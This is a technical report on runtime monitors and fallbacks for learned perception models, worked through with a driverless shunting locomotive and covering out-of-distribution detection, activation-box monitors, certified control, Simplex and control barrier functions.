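# Runtime monitoring of learned models with separate safety and security layers

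## What is a runtime monitor, and why do safety and security ask different things of it?

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system while it operates and raises an alarm, or intervenes, when the system breaks a stated condition. The idea is older than machine learning and has several names, including "safety kernel", "safety bag" and "emergency layer" (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*). Monitors are now also used with learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. One example is a neural network that finds people in camera images. Nobody can tell from the network's millions of numerical parameters what it will do with a new image, so engineers who want to use it in a dangerous place add a simpler monitor that they can check.

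Safety is the protection of people and surroundings from unintended harm, whether it comes from a fault, an error or an unforeseen situation. Security is protection against people who deliberately try to make the system fail, misbehave or leak information. A runtime monitor has to support both, but this is difficult for a single monitor, mainly because they have opposite requirements for how often engineers should change it.

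### A driverless shunting locomotive

Shunting is moving wagons around a yard at low speed to break up trains and assemble new ones. A driverless shunting locomotive might have a camera facing along the track, a neural network that marks the obstacles in each image, and conventional software that decides from those marks whether to move and how fast. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) describes the same split, in which a learned perception system feeds a deterministic steering system. This design is from a case study that the manufacturer Thales developed for KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI in trains.

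Real projects have come close to this. Russian Railways is testing a TEM7A diesel shunting locomotive with camera-based obstacle detection and an automatic emergency stop, but a driver remains in the cab, according to Soha's Vietnamese news report *Phát hiện chuyến tàu kỳ lạ của Nga*. A passenger train has made driverless runs from depot to station, according to a September 2026 press release from its manufacturer, Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*. Siemens made a separate safety-related platform responsible for bringing that train to a safe state. The train has not yet been approved. Its runs carry no passengers and stay at or below 40 km/h, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents*.

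On the imagined locomotive, the monitor works with a fallback, a simple, separately verified behaviour that takes over when the monitor intervenes. Here the fallback is braking to a stop. One of the simplest monitors, which Ferreira and colleagues describe for a mobile robot, compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. For a vehicle at speed v that brakes with deceleration b after a reaction time t, the stopping distance is vt + v²/(2b). At 40 km/h, assuming for illustration a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, that is about 135 metres. If the laser detects anything on the track within that distance, the monitor triggers the brakes, regardless of the neural network's output for the image.

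A monitor can raise a false alarm by intervening when the system is safe, or miss a hazard by staying silent when the situation is dangerous. Writing its rules by hand does not rule out either error. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, simulated a shunting locomotive in the Munich North yard. The obstacle check in these runs used no learned model. It grouped laser reflections into clusters and braked for any cluster inside the space the vehicle needs to pass. They put cubes with edges of half a metre to three metres on the track. The software handled the cubes smaller than two metres but failed to detect the largest, which are roughly the size of a freight wagon, because its default settings did not produce clusters that big. It also stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track, because its digital map described 1.5 kilometres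 of line with only 27 points and so misplaced the curves.

Reducing a monitor's missed errors tends to increase its false alarms, and vice versa. Roßbach and Leuschel built a monitor for shunting signals. After the network marks a signal in the image, a short program checks whether the marked patch has the expected geometry and rejects it if not. On generated test images, this cut the wrong detections of their smallest network from 4,597 to 2, but it also cut the correct ones from 25,514 to 21,714. If the monitor wrongly rejects a "track free" signal, the locomotive waits unnecessarily, but if it wrongly rejects a "stop" signal, the locomotive may run past it.

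Adding a second protection can make the first one worse, which can be dangerous. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) put a network and this kind of checker in charge of a simulated train and ran each configuration 500 times. With no protection, the train always halted before the first stop signal that the network wrongly detected, so it was safe but useless. They then added a rule based on a map of the yard, which discarded detections where no signal stands and held the train where an expected signal went undetected. This got the train moving, and 82.8 per cent of runs stayed safe. Adding the checker as well lowered the figure to 63.0 per cent, because the checker rejected some genuine stop signals. When the team exempted stop signals from the check, the figure recovered to 80.4 per cent. These percentages come from an imperfect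 network in a demonstrator, so they do not predict how a product would perform, but the same problem could arise in other systems.

False alarms matter on a driverless vehicle because nobody is on board to overrule them. Siemens called avoiding false alarms essential for driverless operation when it announced a field test of obstacle detection on the Berlin S-Bahn. The problem is still open in aviation too. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of monitors for camera-guided aircraft landing, concludes that a system with any one of the tested monitors is still available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

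### Why testing before approval does not settle the matter

Before the locomotive may run, its operator needs a safety case, the documented argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The obstacle detector is the hard part of that case. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) ranks obstacle detection as the most important safety-relevant AI subsystem of a driverless freight train, and notes that approved certification standards for autonomous trains did not yet exist. For conventional software, much of the evidence shows that the program meets a written specification, but nobody has a complete specification of "obstacle".

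In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a working group with members from Airbus, the French railway SNCF and Thales tried to define "pedestrian" in terms a program could test in an image. They started with the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that but leads only to "human", and further definitions never give the program anything it could test. The group concluded that the training data must count as part of the specification. For the locomotive, this means that thousands of labelled photographs partly define what an obstacle is, and that whatever the photographers left out also affects the definition.

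Yan and Bengtsson (2026) write in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* that a detector at a railway level crossing should ignore newspapers, cardboard boxes and umbrellas that nobody is holding, though the formal criteria may differ from country to country. But in earlier interviews with 68 train drivers, cited by Müller and Schmidt (2024) in *Beyond object identification*, the risk of a cardboard box depended on its size, position and contents. Müller and Schmidt themselves showed 33 drivers pictures of possible obstacles and asked them to explain their judgements. When a picture included people, the drivers reasoned about what those people were doing and what they had in mind. Drivers treat a track worker beside the rails differently from a child there, even though both belong to the same class of object. Braking for both would be cautious, but braking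 for every potential obstacle would make the railway far too inefficient.

Schäfer and Cichon avoid the problem of definition by testing with plain cubes, the smallest with half-metre edges, and checking only whether something is in the way. They chose this approach partly because tests with named objects can never be complete, and partly because they judge that learned obstacle classification is not yet ready for licensing. The approach is sensible, but a cube does not closely resemble some obstacles, such as a person lying flat between the rails.

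Delseny and colleagues show that a network's error rate on test images doesn't establish its failure rate in operation, even if all parties accept the images as good enough. Safety engineers count failures per hour, so they have to multiply the error rate by the number of obstacles the system meets in an hour. Suppose the network misses one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, where a car meets one obstacle a minute, it fails 0.001 × 60 = 0.06 times per hour, or roughly once every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same network fails once in a thousand hours. The calculation also assumes that the error rate on the test images carries over to real operation, and in 2021 Delseny and colleagues knew of no practical method for establishing that.

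Conditions also change after approval. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used in winter, when people dress differently. Some objects fall outside every category in the training data. In a stress test in *RailVQA* (2026), a detector for people and cars output "No objects" for all twenty frames of a sequence in which a bicycle lay across the rails. A monitor that checked only the detector's output would have missed the hazard. Engineers cannot rely on the network to flag its own doubtful cases, because neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence.

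The missing specification also makes the monitor's job harder. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that a monitor with a clear specification can raise an alarm when the system violates it, but where engineers have only sample data, the monitor must predict from the samples whether the current input is safe. The laser rule avoids this prediction by ignoring what the obstacle is, but it therefore also triggers stops for harmless objects. Other kinds of detector make this trade-off differently.

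### What changes when someone is trying to break it

All of the failures so far were unintended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses intent to separate safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. Its example is a message sent from one person to another, and it applies equally well to an image sent from the locomotive's camera to its computer.

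Electrical noise may corrupt the image on its way to the computer. To detect this, the camera attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the image data with a public formula. The computer applies the same formula to the data it receives and compares the results. If noise has flipped some bits, the two numbers almost certainly differ, and the computer discards the image. A 32-bit checksum misses roughly one in four billion randomly scrambled messages, which is a good safety argument. But suppose an attacker has access to the cable. He can substitute an image of an empty track and attach a new checksum calculated with the public formula, so the numbers always match. To detect this substitution, the camera needs a message authentication code, a similar short number whose calculation also requires a secret key. Without the key, the attacker cannot produce a valid code for his false image.

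The four-billion figure doesn't apply here because it describes random noise, whereas an attacker looks for the one case that gets through and then uses it again. Similarly, the neural network's error rate on ordinary images gives no bound on how often it fails on images designed to defeat it. Ferreira and colleagues warn that such inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too. The attacker may not even need the cable; in their example, someone paints black lines on a road so that a car's network takes them for lane markings. A locomotive that hits a worker because of fog on the lens does the same harm as one that hits him because of a forged image, but engineers need different tools to prevent the two accidents.

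AI companies often call a chatbot filter against deliberate misuse, such as one that blocks requests for malicious code, a "safety" measure. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* also counts malicious use under safety, and they themselves write of "safety filters" when they describe an attacker getting past one. Throughout this report, the choice between "safety" and "security" depends on intent, so a filter against deliberate misuse belongs to security, whatever its maker calls it, and a rule that stops the locomotive in fog belongs to safety.

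### Evidence that ages and protection that ages

Safety evidence describes the product that engineers tested, so every later change, even a well-meant one, weakens the safety case. Schäfer and Cichon made 56 test runs and found that the clustering settings need adjusting. Once someone adjusts them, the 56 runs no longer describe the current software, and only new runs can show whether the locomotive still stops for the small cubes.

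Security protection loses its value if the software never changes. People often discover vulnerabilities long after release, as *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) explains, and the standard remedy is to update continuously so that users get each fix as soon as it exists. When other software depends on a model's old outputs, updates slow down and exploitable weaknesses persist for long periods. Freezing the locomotive's software to keep its safety case valid therefore leaves any weakness found later unfixed. But an operator who patches it every week is running it under a safety case written for an older version. A changed railway product needs new approval, and attackers can exploit a weakness while the operator waits for it.

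*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes a functional safety approach in which engineers may treat a learned component as not safety-related if its monitor is sufficiently independent of it. Independence means that they have removed the causes that could disable both and the paths by which a failure in one could spread to the other. The monitor must then meet the safety level that the learned component would otherwise have needed. Engineers therefore have to demonstrate the safety of the monitor instead, which is small and can stay unchanged for years. However, this approach deals only with unintended failures.

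The two-layer proposal extends the same thinking to attackers. The safety layer consists of the monitor, the fallback, and the rule for switching to it. The safety case depends on this layer, so engineers change it rarely and only with fresh approval. The security layer consists of the filters, authentication and attack detectors around the system, and engineers update it as threats change. An interface contract sets limits on delay, availability and message format that the security layer must meet so that the safety case stays valid through each update. The proposal is still untested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) instead combines safety and security protections in one simpler monitor. Separating the layers helps the locomotive only if an updated filter cannot delay a camera image long enough to disrupt the braking calculation, and only if getting through the filters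 does not also disable the monitor.

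## How can a monitor tell that a learned model is wrong?

During testing, engineers find a network's errors by comparing its output with human labels. Images captured on a moving locomotive have no labels, so the monitor has to measure something else that tends to change when the network is wrong: how unusual the image is, what values the network computes internally, whether the output is plausible, or what a second sensor measures. For several popular methods, the link between the measurement and the error is quite weak.

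### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A network usually does well on images similar to those it learned from and worse on others, so much of the research concerns "out-of-distribution" detection, which flags inputs that are unlike the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong target for a safety monitor. The paper defines the scope of a network f as the set of inputs that f gets right, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer for x. An ideal monitor raises an alarm for every input outside this set and for none inside it. The set of inputs that resemble the training data overlaps only partly with D_f.

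Their examples come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they brightened a picture of a cat by a factor of four, it no longer resembled the training images, but the network still labelled it correctly. A detector of unfamiliar images would raise a false alarm here. The network also mislabelled an ordinary, unaltered picture of a frog, a hazard the detector would miss. At a brightness factor of two, the network's accuracy fell from 94 to 80 per cent, but the definition of "unfamiliar" does not settle whether such images count.

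Errors on familiar images can be systematic. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of engineers who choose the training settings with the best overall score and end up with a model that has not learned a particular traffic sign. An obstacle detector could similarly fail to learn a rare obstacle, because a rare class hardly affects the overall score.

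Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which was possible because they knew which test images came from the original collection and which they had altered or taken from elsewhere. In at least half of the tests with entirely new kinds of object, it missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were distorted or deliberately manipulated. The missed errors occur on familiar images, so better detection of unfamiliar ones cannot eliminate them, although the exact percentage depends on the mix of images in the test.

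### Checking the input

Some monitors check the input before the network processes it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the aircraft-landing study, includes two such monitors to protect a network that finds the runway in a camera image.

One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude, measured by sensors other than the camera, lie within the approach for which the engineers designed the system. For example, the roll angle must be between −10 and 10 degrees. A similar monitor on the locomotive could check its speed and its position in the yard. Such rules are simple enough to verify, but they cover only conditions that engineers wrote down and sensors measure. The design also required clear daylight without fog or rain, which this monitor could not check because the data contained no weather information.

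The other monitor computes four numbers from each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It learns the usual range of each from the training images and raises an alarm when a new image has an extreme value, for example in the outermost 1 per cent. This works for a dirty lens or a failing camera, but not for an overturned truck, which is Ferreira and colleagues' example of a known object in an unfamiliar state. An image of the truck can have normal brightness and edges overall.

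More elaborate input monitors learn what normal images contain. Some use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unusual. Others use a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments which found that generative models sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones.

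### Checking the activations

A neural network processes an image in layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. In layers close to the output, images of the same class tend to produce similar activations. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) used this similarity in *Outside the Box* to build a monitor that needs only minimum and maximum activations.

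Their worked example has two neurons. Suppose that the class is "person" and that five training images produce the activation pairs (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The first neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39. Drawn on a graph, these two ranges form a rectangle, which is the box for "person". Now the network labels a new image "person":

- If the activations are (0.03, 0.35), both values lie inside their ranges and the monitor accepts the label.
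- If they are (0.03, 0.45), the second value is above 0.39 and the monitor raises an alarm.

Each class has its own box. In the example, the other class has a box from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If this class is "wagon", an image with activations (0.40, 0.48) is an ordinary wagon, but the monitor raises an alarm if the network labels it "person". A real layer may have hundreds of neurons, but the check is still fast because each neuron needs only two comparisons.

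The box also includes combinations that never occurred in training. It accepts (0.04, 0.39), although no training image came close to that pair of values. Henzinger and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting the training images of a class into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each. Engineers can also widen the boxes slightly, which prevents false alarms for images just outside the edge but makes the monitor miss more errors. Misclassified training images are best left out, since a single one can stretch a box considerably. Guérin and colleagues found that, on average, leaving them out raised the share of the network's errors that the monitor detected from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68 per cent.

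A more basic limitation is that a network learns only the features that help it distinguish its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because the network had never been trained to tell the two apart. A common detector that measures the distance to the training activations scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The same overlap would affect a monitor that uses boxes instead of distances.

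To find the best result that any monitor of this kind could achieve, they then trained a simple classifier on activations from both familiar and foreign images. A real monitor would not have the foreign images in advance. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder foreign images from the familiar ones. Larger models and more training data did not remove the problem.

If a monitor checks only the activations behind each object that an object detector marks, it has nothing to check when the detector misses an object. Some monitors therefore use earlier layers, which process the whole scene. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes one such monitor from 2024, which looks for missed objects in laser data. Its developers found earlier layers more useful than the final one. Any monitor of activations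 is specific to one trained network, so engineers have to rebuild it after retraining.

### Checking the output

The simplest output check uses the network's own confidence. A classifier usually computes a probability for each class, and the monitor raises an alarm if the highest one is below a threshold. Li and colleagues note that this method still does about as well on standard tests as more complicated ones. But it measures uncertainty among the classes the network was trained on, not whether any of them is right. A network trained only on cars and trucks may label a dog "truck" with high confidence if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. Conversely, a familiar but ambiguous image can produce low confidence and a false alarm.

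Other checks compare the output with rules about the world. They may flag an object of impossible size, a label that flips from one image to the next, or an obstacle that suddenly disappears. A wagon standing 50 metres ahead cannot be gone a tenth of a second later. Such rules catch erratic errors but miss steady ones. For example, the *RailVQA* detector that overlooked the bicycle in every frame would pass any check for consistency over time.

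A second sensor, such as the laser in the locomotive rule, can catch steady errors because it does not depend on the network. But raw laser data also need interpretation. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, give the example of a car in falling snow, where some laser pulses bounce off snowflakes. If the monitor brakes only when at least 10 per cent of the measured points are close, it misses a motorcycle that blocks fewer points. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle, but snow could then stop the car. Software that recognises snowflakes might solve this, but it would make the monitor too complex to verify.

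### Making the model supply evidence

Jackson and colleagues concluded that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot be simple enough to verify while also avoiding needless interventions and catching the dangerous cases. Their alternative, certified control, leaves the difficult work to the unverified main system, which must send the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, the sensor data that support it and, where needed, an interpretation of those data. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is much easier than producing it, just as checking a solved sudoku is easier than solving one.

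With a laser sensor, a pulse that returns from a point 100 metres away shows that nothing blocked its path up to that point. The main system selects a set of these distant points, leaving out reflections from snowflakes, and proposes to drive on. It can use any selection algorithm, including a neural network. The monitor checks that the points came from the sensor, are far enough away, and cover the whole path densely enough. A motorcycle in the way would leave a gap in the points, and the main system cannot fill it with invented points because the sensor cryptographically signs its data. The spacing of the points determines the smallest obstacle that the check is sure to catch. The sensor itself must still be trustworthy.

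Roßbach and Leuschel built a shunting-signal checker that uses certified control, with a camera in place of the laser. The certificate consists of the image, the type of signal that the network detected, and a rectangle marking its position. The checker cuts out the rectangle, converts it to greyscale and traces the outlines in it with standard image-processing software. It then looks for two shapes that do not overlap, have areas within 20 per cent of each other and point in a similar direction. That direction must be within 18 degrees of the angle for the detected signal, which is 0 degrees for "stop" and 45 degrees for "track free".

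The 2025 version of the study used a larger test set, made by pasting 74,935 distorted signals into images from train journeys. It tested networks of three sizes, which made 17,440, 3,044 and 10,135 wrong detections. The checker let through one wrong detection from each of the first two networks and none from the third, but it also rejected 19, 19 and 9 per cent of the three networks' correct detections. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds, less than the network took.

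The checker's result on wrong detections is impressive, but it cannot help when a network overlooks a signal, because there is then no certificate to check. The three networks often overlooked signals. They correctly detected only 54 to 65 per cent of them before the checker rejected anything, and 44 to 53 per cent afterwards. The distortions were deliberately strong, so these rates are a poor guide to performance in a real yard. The checker was also a prototype that the researchers had not yet formally verified.

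Obstacle detection would be harder than signal detection. A certificate for a signal has to show that an object with a fixed shape is present, whereas a certificate that lets the locomotive drive on has to show that nothing is on the track. Distant laser points can show this directly, but no simple geometric rule can establish from a camera image that the track is empty. Certified control of the locomotive therefore looks more promising with a laser than with the camera alone.

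### Training a second model to predict errors

Engineers can also train a monitor on examples of the network's failures. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues at the universities of York and Oxford did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs (*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, 2024). They started with 4,110 German sign images, on which the network was 98 per cent accurate, and added artificial haze and blur. They made the haze by mixing each pixel value x with a fog colour C according to x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, so that ε = 0 leaves the image unchanged and ε = 1 would leave only fog. Combining five levels of haze with five of blur gave 25 versions of the data set, or 102,750 images.

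They then measured the network's accuracy on each version. It was at least 70 per cent on 15 versions, between 40 and 70 per cent on seven, and below 40 per cent on three. These bands stood for normal driving, reduced speed and stopping. They trained a second neural network to predict the band from a single image. It predicted the right band for 92 per cent of the images held back for testing.

For comparison, a monitor that always answered "normal" would be right 60 per cent of the time, because 15 of the 25 versions belong to the top band. The team also shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so the same sign could appear in both with different amounts of haze. The landing study avoided this problem by keeping all images of a runway in the same set.

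The monitor predicts how well the network does in certain conditions, not whether it is right about a particular image. If the network is 75 per cent accurate in light haze, the monitor treats every image in that haze as "normal", including the quarter that the network gets wrong. The prediction could still be useful on the locomotive, for example to reduce speed as fog thickens. But the monitor is also a learned model, trained on two artificial distortions, and it may fail on a third, such as glare from a low sun. A safety case that relied on the monitor would also need evidence that this second neural network is reliable.

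### Measuring what a monitor achieves

Accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor. If the network is right on 99 per cent of images, a monitor that never raises an alarm is also 99 per cent accurate. The landing study uses three measures, each a share of all images:

- Hazards removed: the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its output.
- Hazards left: the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its output.
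- Availability lost: the network is right but the monitor rejects its output.

The first two add up to the network's error rate. The share of errors the monitor misses is the hazards left divided by this error rate. The false-alarm rate is the availability lost divided by the share of images the network gets right.

The researchers trained a small detection network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an output as correct only if the marked and true rectangles shared at least 70 per cent of the area they covered together. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images. Besides the two input monitors, they tested a box monitor on the network's activations.

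| Monitor | Hazards removed | Hazards left | Availability lost | Errors missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 77% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80% | 19% |
| Activation boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 80% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 52% | 39% |

Each monitor alone missed about four errors in five. The one based on image statistics rejected 20 per cent of the wrong outputs and 19 per cent of the right ones, so rejecting a fifth of all images at random would have worked about as well. The boxes were clearly better than chance. The three monitors mostly caught different errors, so together they rejected almost half of the wrong outputs, but they also rejected 39 per cent of the right ones. Of the outputs that passed all three, about 18 per cent were still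 wrong, compared with 20 per cent without any monitor. The monitors were deliberately simple, so more sophisticated ones may well do better.

The results changed when the researchers distorted the test images. In the heaviest artificial fog, the network was wrong on 29.3 per cent of images. The image-statistics monitor left only 1.2 per cent as hazards, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including 94 per cent of the correct outputs. A locomotive with this monitor would stop in heavy fog even though its network still worked on most images. The boxes accepted too much instead. In the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, and the boxes missed 94 per cent of these errors. The noise disturbs the activations that this monitor depends on, which is a good reason to filter out badly distorted images first.

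False alarms become a bigger problem as the network improves. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of errors and has a false-alarm rate of only 1 per cent, far better than any in the table. If the network is wrong on one image in a thousand, then 100,000 images contain 100 errors. The monitor catches 90 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several high-risk images before giving a warning. This would help prevent isolated false alarms, but at 40 km/h the locomotive travels another 11 metres for every second of waiting.

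*RESCUE* (2026) tests whether using a monitor is better than never intervening for robots whose learned models turn camera images and instructions into movements. It penalizes needless interventions as well as failures. In the two main tests, which used strong models, it found no evidence that any of the monitors had a lower total penalty than never intervening. With weakened models that failed more often, one monitor had a lower penalty in three of six tests, and its largest gain came where the robot failed 34 per cent of the time. When the robot responded to an alarm with a scripted recovery instead of stopping and starting again, the extra penalty from using a monitor fell by a factor of between 3 and 13.

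## How does a monitor with a fallback protect a system whose model cannot be verified?

A monitor's alarm protects a system only if it triggers a safe response. In runtime assurance, the monitor switches control from an unverified controller to a verified fallback before the system becomes unsafe. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s so that factories and military systems could install new control software without risking a breakdown.

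### A safe way to install risky software

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant. The last change to the control software had halted production and cost thousands of dollars, so the line manager wanted no more changes. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, but this does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

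Simplex allows the old and new versions of a controller to issue different commands as long as both keep the equipment within its limits. The trusted software therefore monitors the equipment instead of comparing commands. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands above its pivot and falls over without constant correction. Sha and colleagues invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. They report that these changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

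*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives a simpler example, from Sha. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and they set a timer. If it finishes in time, a short check shows whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

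A vehicle is harder to protect because there may be no way to check whether a driving command is correct. Simplex checks only whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe after the vehicle carries out the command. On the locomotive, the unverified controller is the camera's neural network together with the software that sets the speed. The fallback brakes the locomotive to a stop and does not have to do the controller's job of shunting wagons. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. Engineers can verify the brakes far more easily than a neural network.

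According to Sha, engineers must still verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed to be possible.

### The recoverable set

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits. The recoverable set contains the admissible states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. Some admissible states lie outside this set because a vehicle's momentum can make a collision inevitable before it happens.

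For the locomotive, the state is its speed v and the length d of track ahead that the sensors show to be clear. The recoverable set consists of all states in which d is at least the stopping distance from the earlier formula, with a delay T and a braking rate b:

d ≥ vT + v²/(2b)

A locomotive with a speed of 10 m/s, a braking rate of 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds has better brakes and a faster reaction than the one in the earlier example. It travels 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres before the brakes take hold and 10²/2 = 50 metres while braking to a stop, so the monitor must act while at least 55 metres of track are clear. If an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, the state is admissible because the locomotive has not hit anything yet, but it will hit the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s even if the monitor acts immediately.

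The monitor has to switch slightly before the 55-metre limit, because it checks only at intervals and the unverified controller could do anything in between. Suppose it checks ten times a second and finds 55.5 metres clear, which is enough, so it does nothing. If the controller then accelerates at 0.5 m/s², a tenth of a second later the locomotive has 54.5 metres left but needs 55.5 because it is moving faster. A common solution is to shrink the recoverable set by the most the state can change between checks, here about 1.5 metres, and to switch when the locomotive leaves the smaller set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative in which the monitor predicts the state each command would lead to and accepts the command only if that state is recoverable.

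Few systems have a recoverable set as simple as the braking formula. For the others, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that the manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers who use such checks don't need to verify the fallback in advance. If the fallback fails to produce a safe plan, the system can carry out the last plan that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks that sometimes issued unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft.

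Obstacles can also move. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) deals with this by computing all the positions a vehicle and its opponent could reach within a short time, and switching to the fallback if the two regions overlap. If a wagon rolls towards the locomotive at 2 m/s, it covers 21 metres during the 10.5 seconds the locomotive takes to stop. The monitor would then have to allow 76 metres instead of 55, and the wagon would still run into the stationary locomotive.

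These calculations assume the brakes perform as expected. On wet rails that halve the braking rate, the locomotive needs 105 metres. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical failures can change a system's behaviour in ways that stop the original Simplex design from working. Engineers can base the calculation on the worst braking they consider credible, but the monitor then intervenes earlier on dry days as well.

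The calculations also assume that d is correct, so the monitor has to measure d with the laser and not rely on the neural network. It must also treat any track that the laser cannot see as blocked. The laser measurement does not protect the system if an attacker can falsify it.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. In traditional Simplex, the fallback keeps control forever, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The design in that paper hands control back and retrains the neural network after its mistakes. If the monitor hands control back as soon as the state is recoverable, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers, turning the locomotive's brakes on and off. Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin or a person's approval before control returns.

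### Correcting an action or removing it from the choice

Simplex replaces a rejected command entirely, so the locomotive goes straight from normal driving to full braking. Another type of monitor, a safety filter, changes the command as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as an optimisation problem. The controller outputs a desired action u_des, and the filter chooses the action u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to a condition that keeps the system recoverable.

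Engineers can derive the condition from a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For the locomotive, ignoring the delay, h = d − v²/(2b). The condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a constant that the engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For the locomotive, the condition limits the acceleration a to

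a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 10 m/s, with b = 1 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, this gives the following limits:

| Clear track | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 30 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| 70 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 60 m | 10 m | −0.5 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 50 m | 0 m | −1 m/s² (full braking) |

If the controller brakes harder than the limit requires, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, braking starts earlier than with Simplex and builds up gradually. The filter needs a model of how every action affects h, and generally more computing power than a switch.

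A shield removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses. Suppose the controller can choose once a second to accelerate at 0.5 m/s², hold its speed, brake at 0.5 m/s² or brake at 1 m/s². At 10 m/s with 58 metres clear, again ignoring the delay, holding speed for a second would leave 48 metres, but the locomotive needs 50 to stop. Accelerating would be worse. The shield removes both options, but the controller can still choose between gentle and full braking. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers also use shields during training, when a model that learns by trial and error might otherwise try something dangerous.

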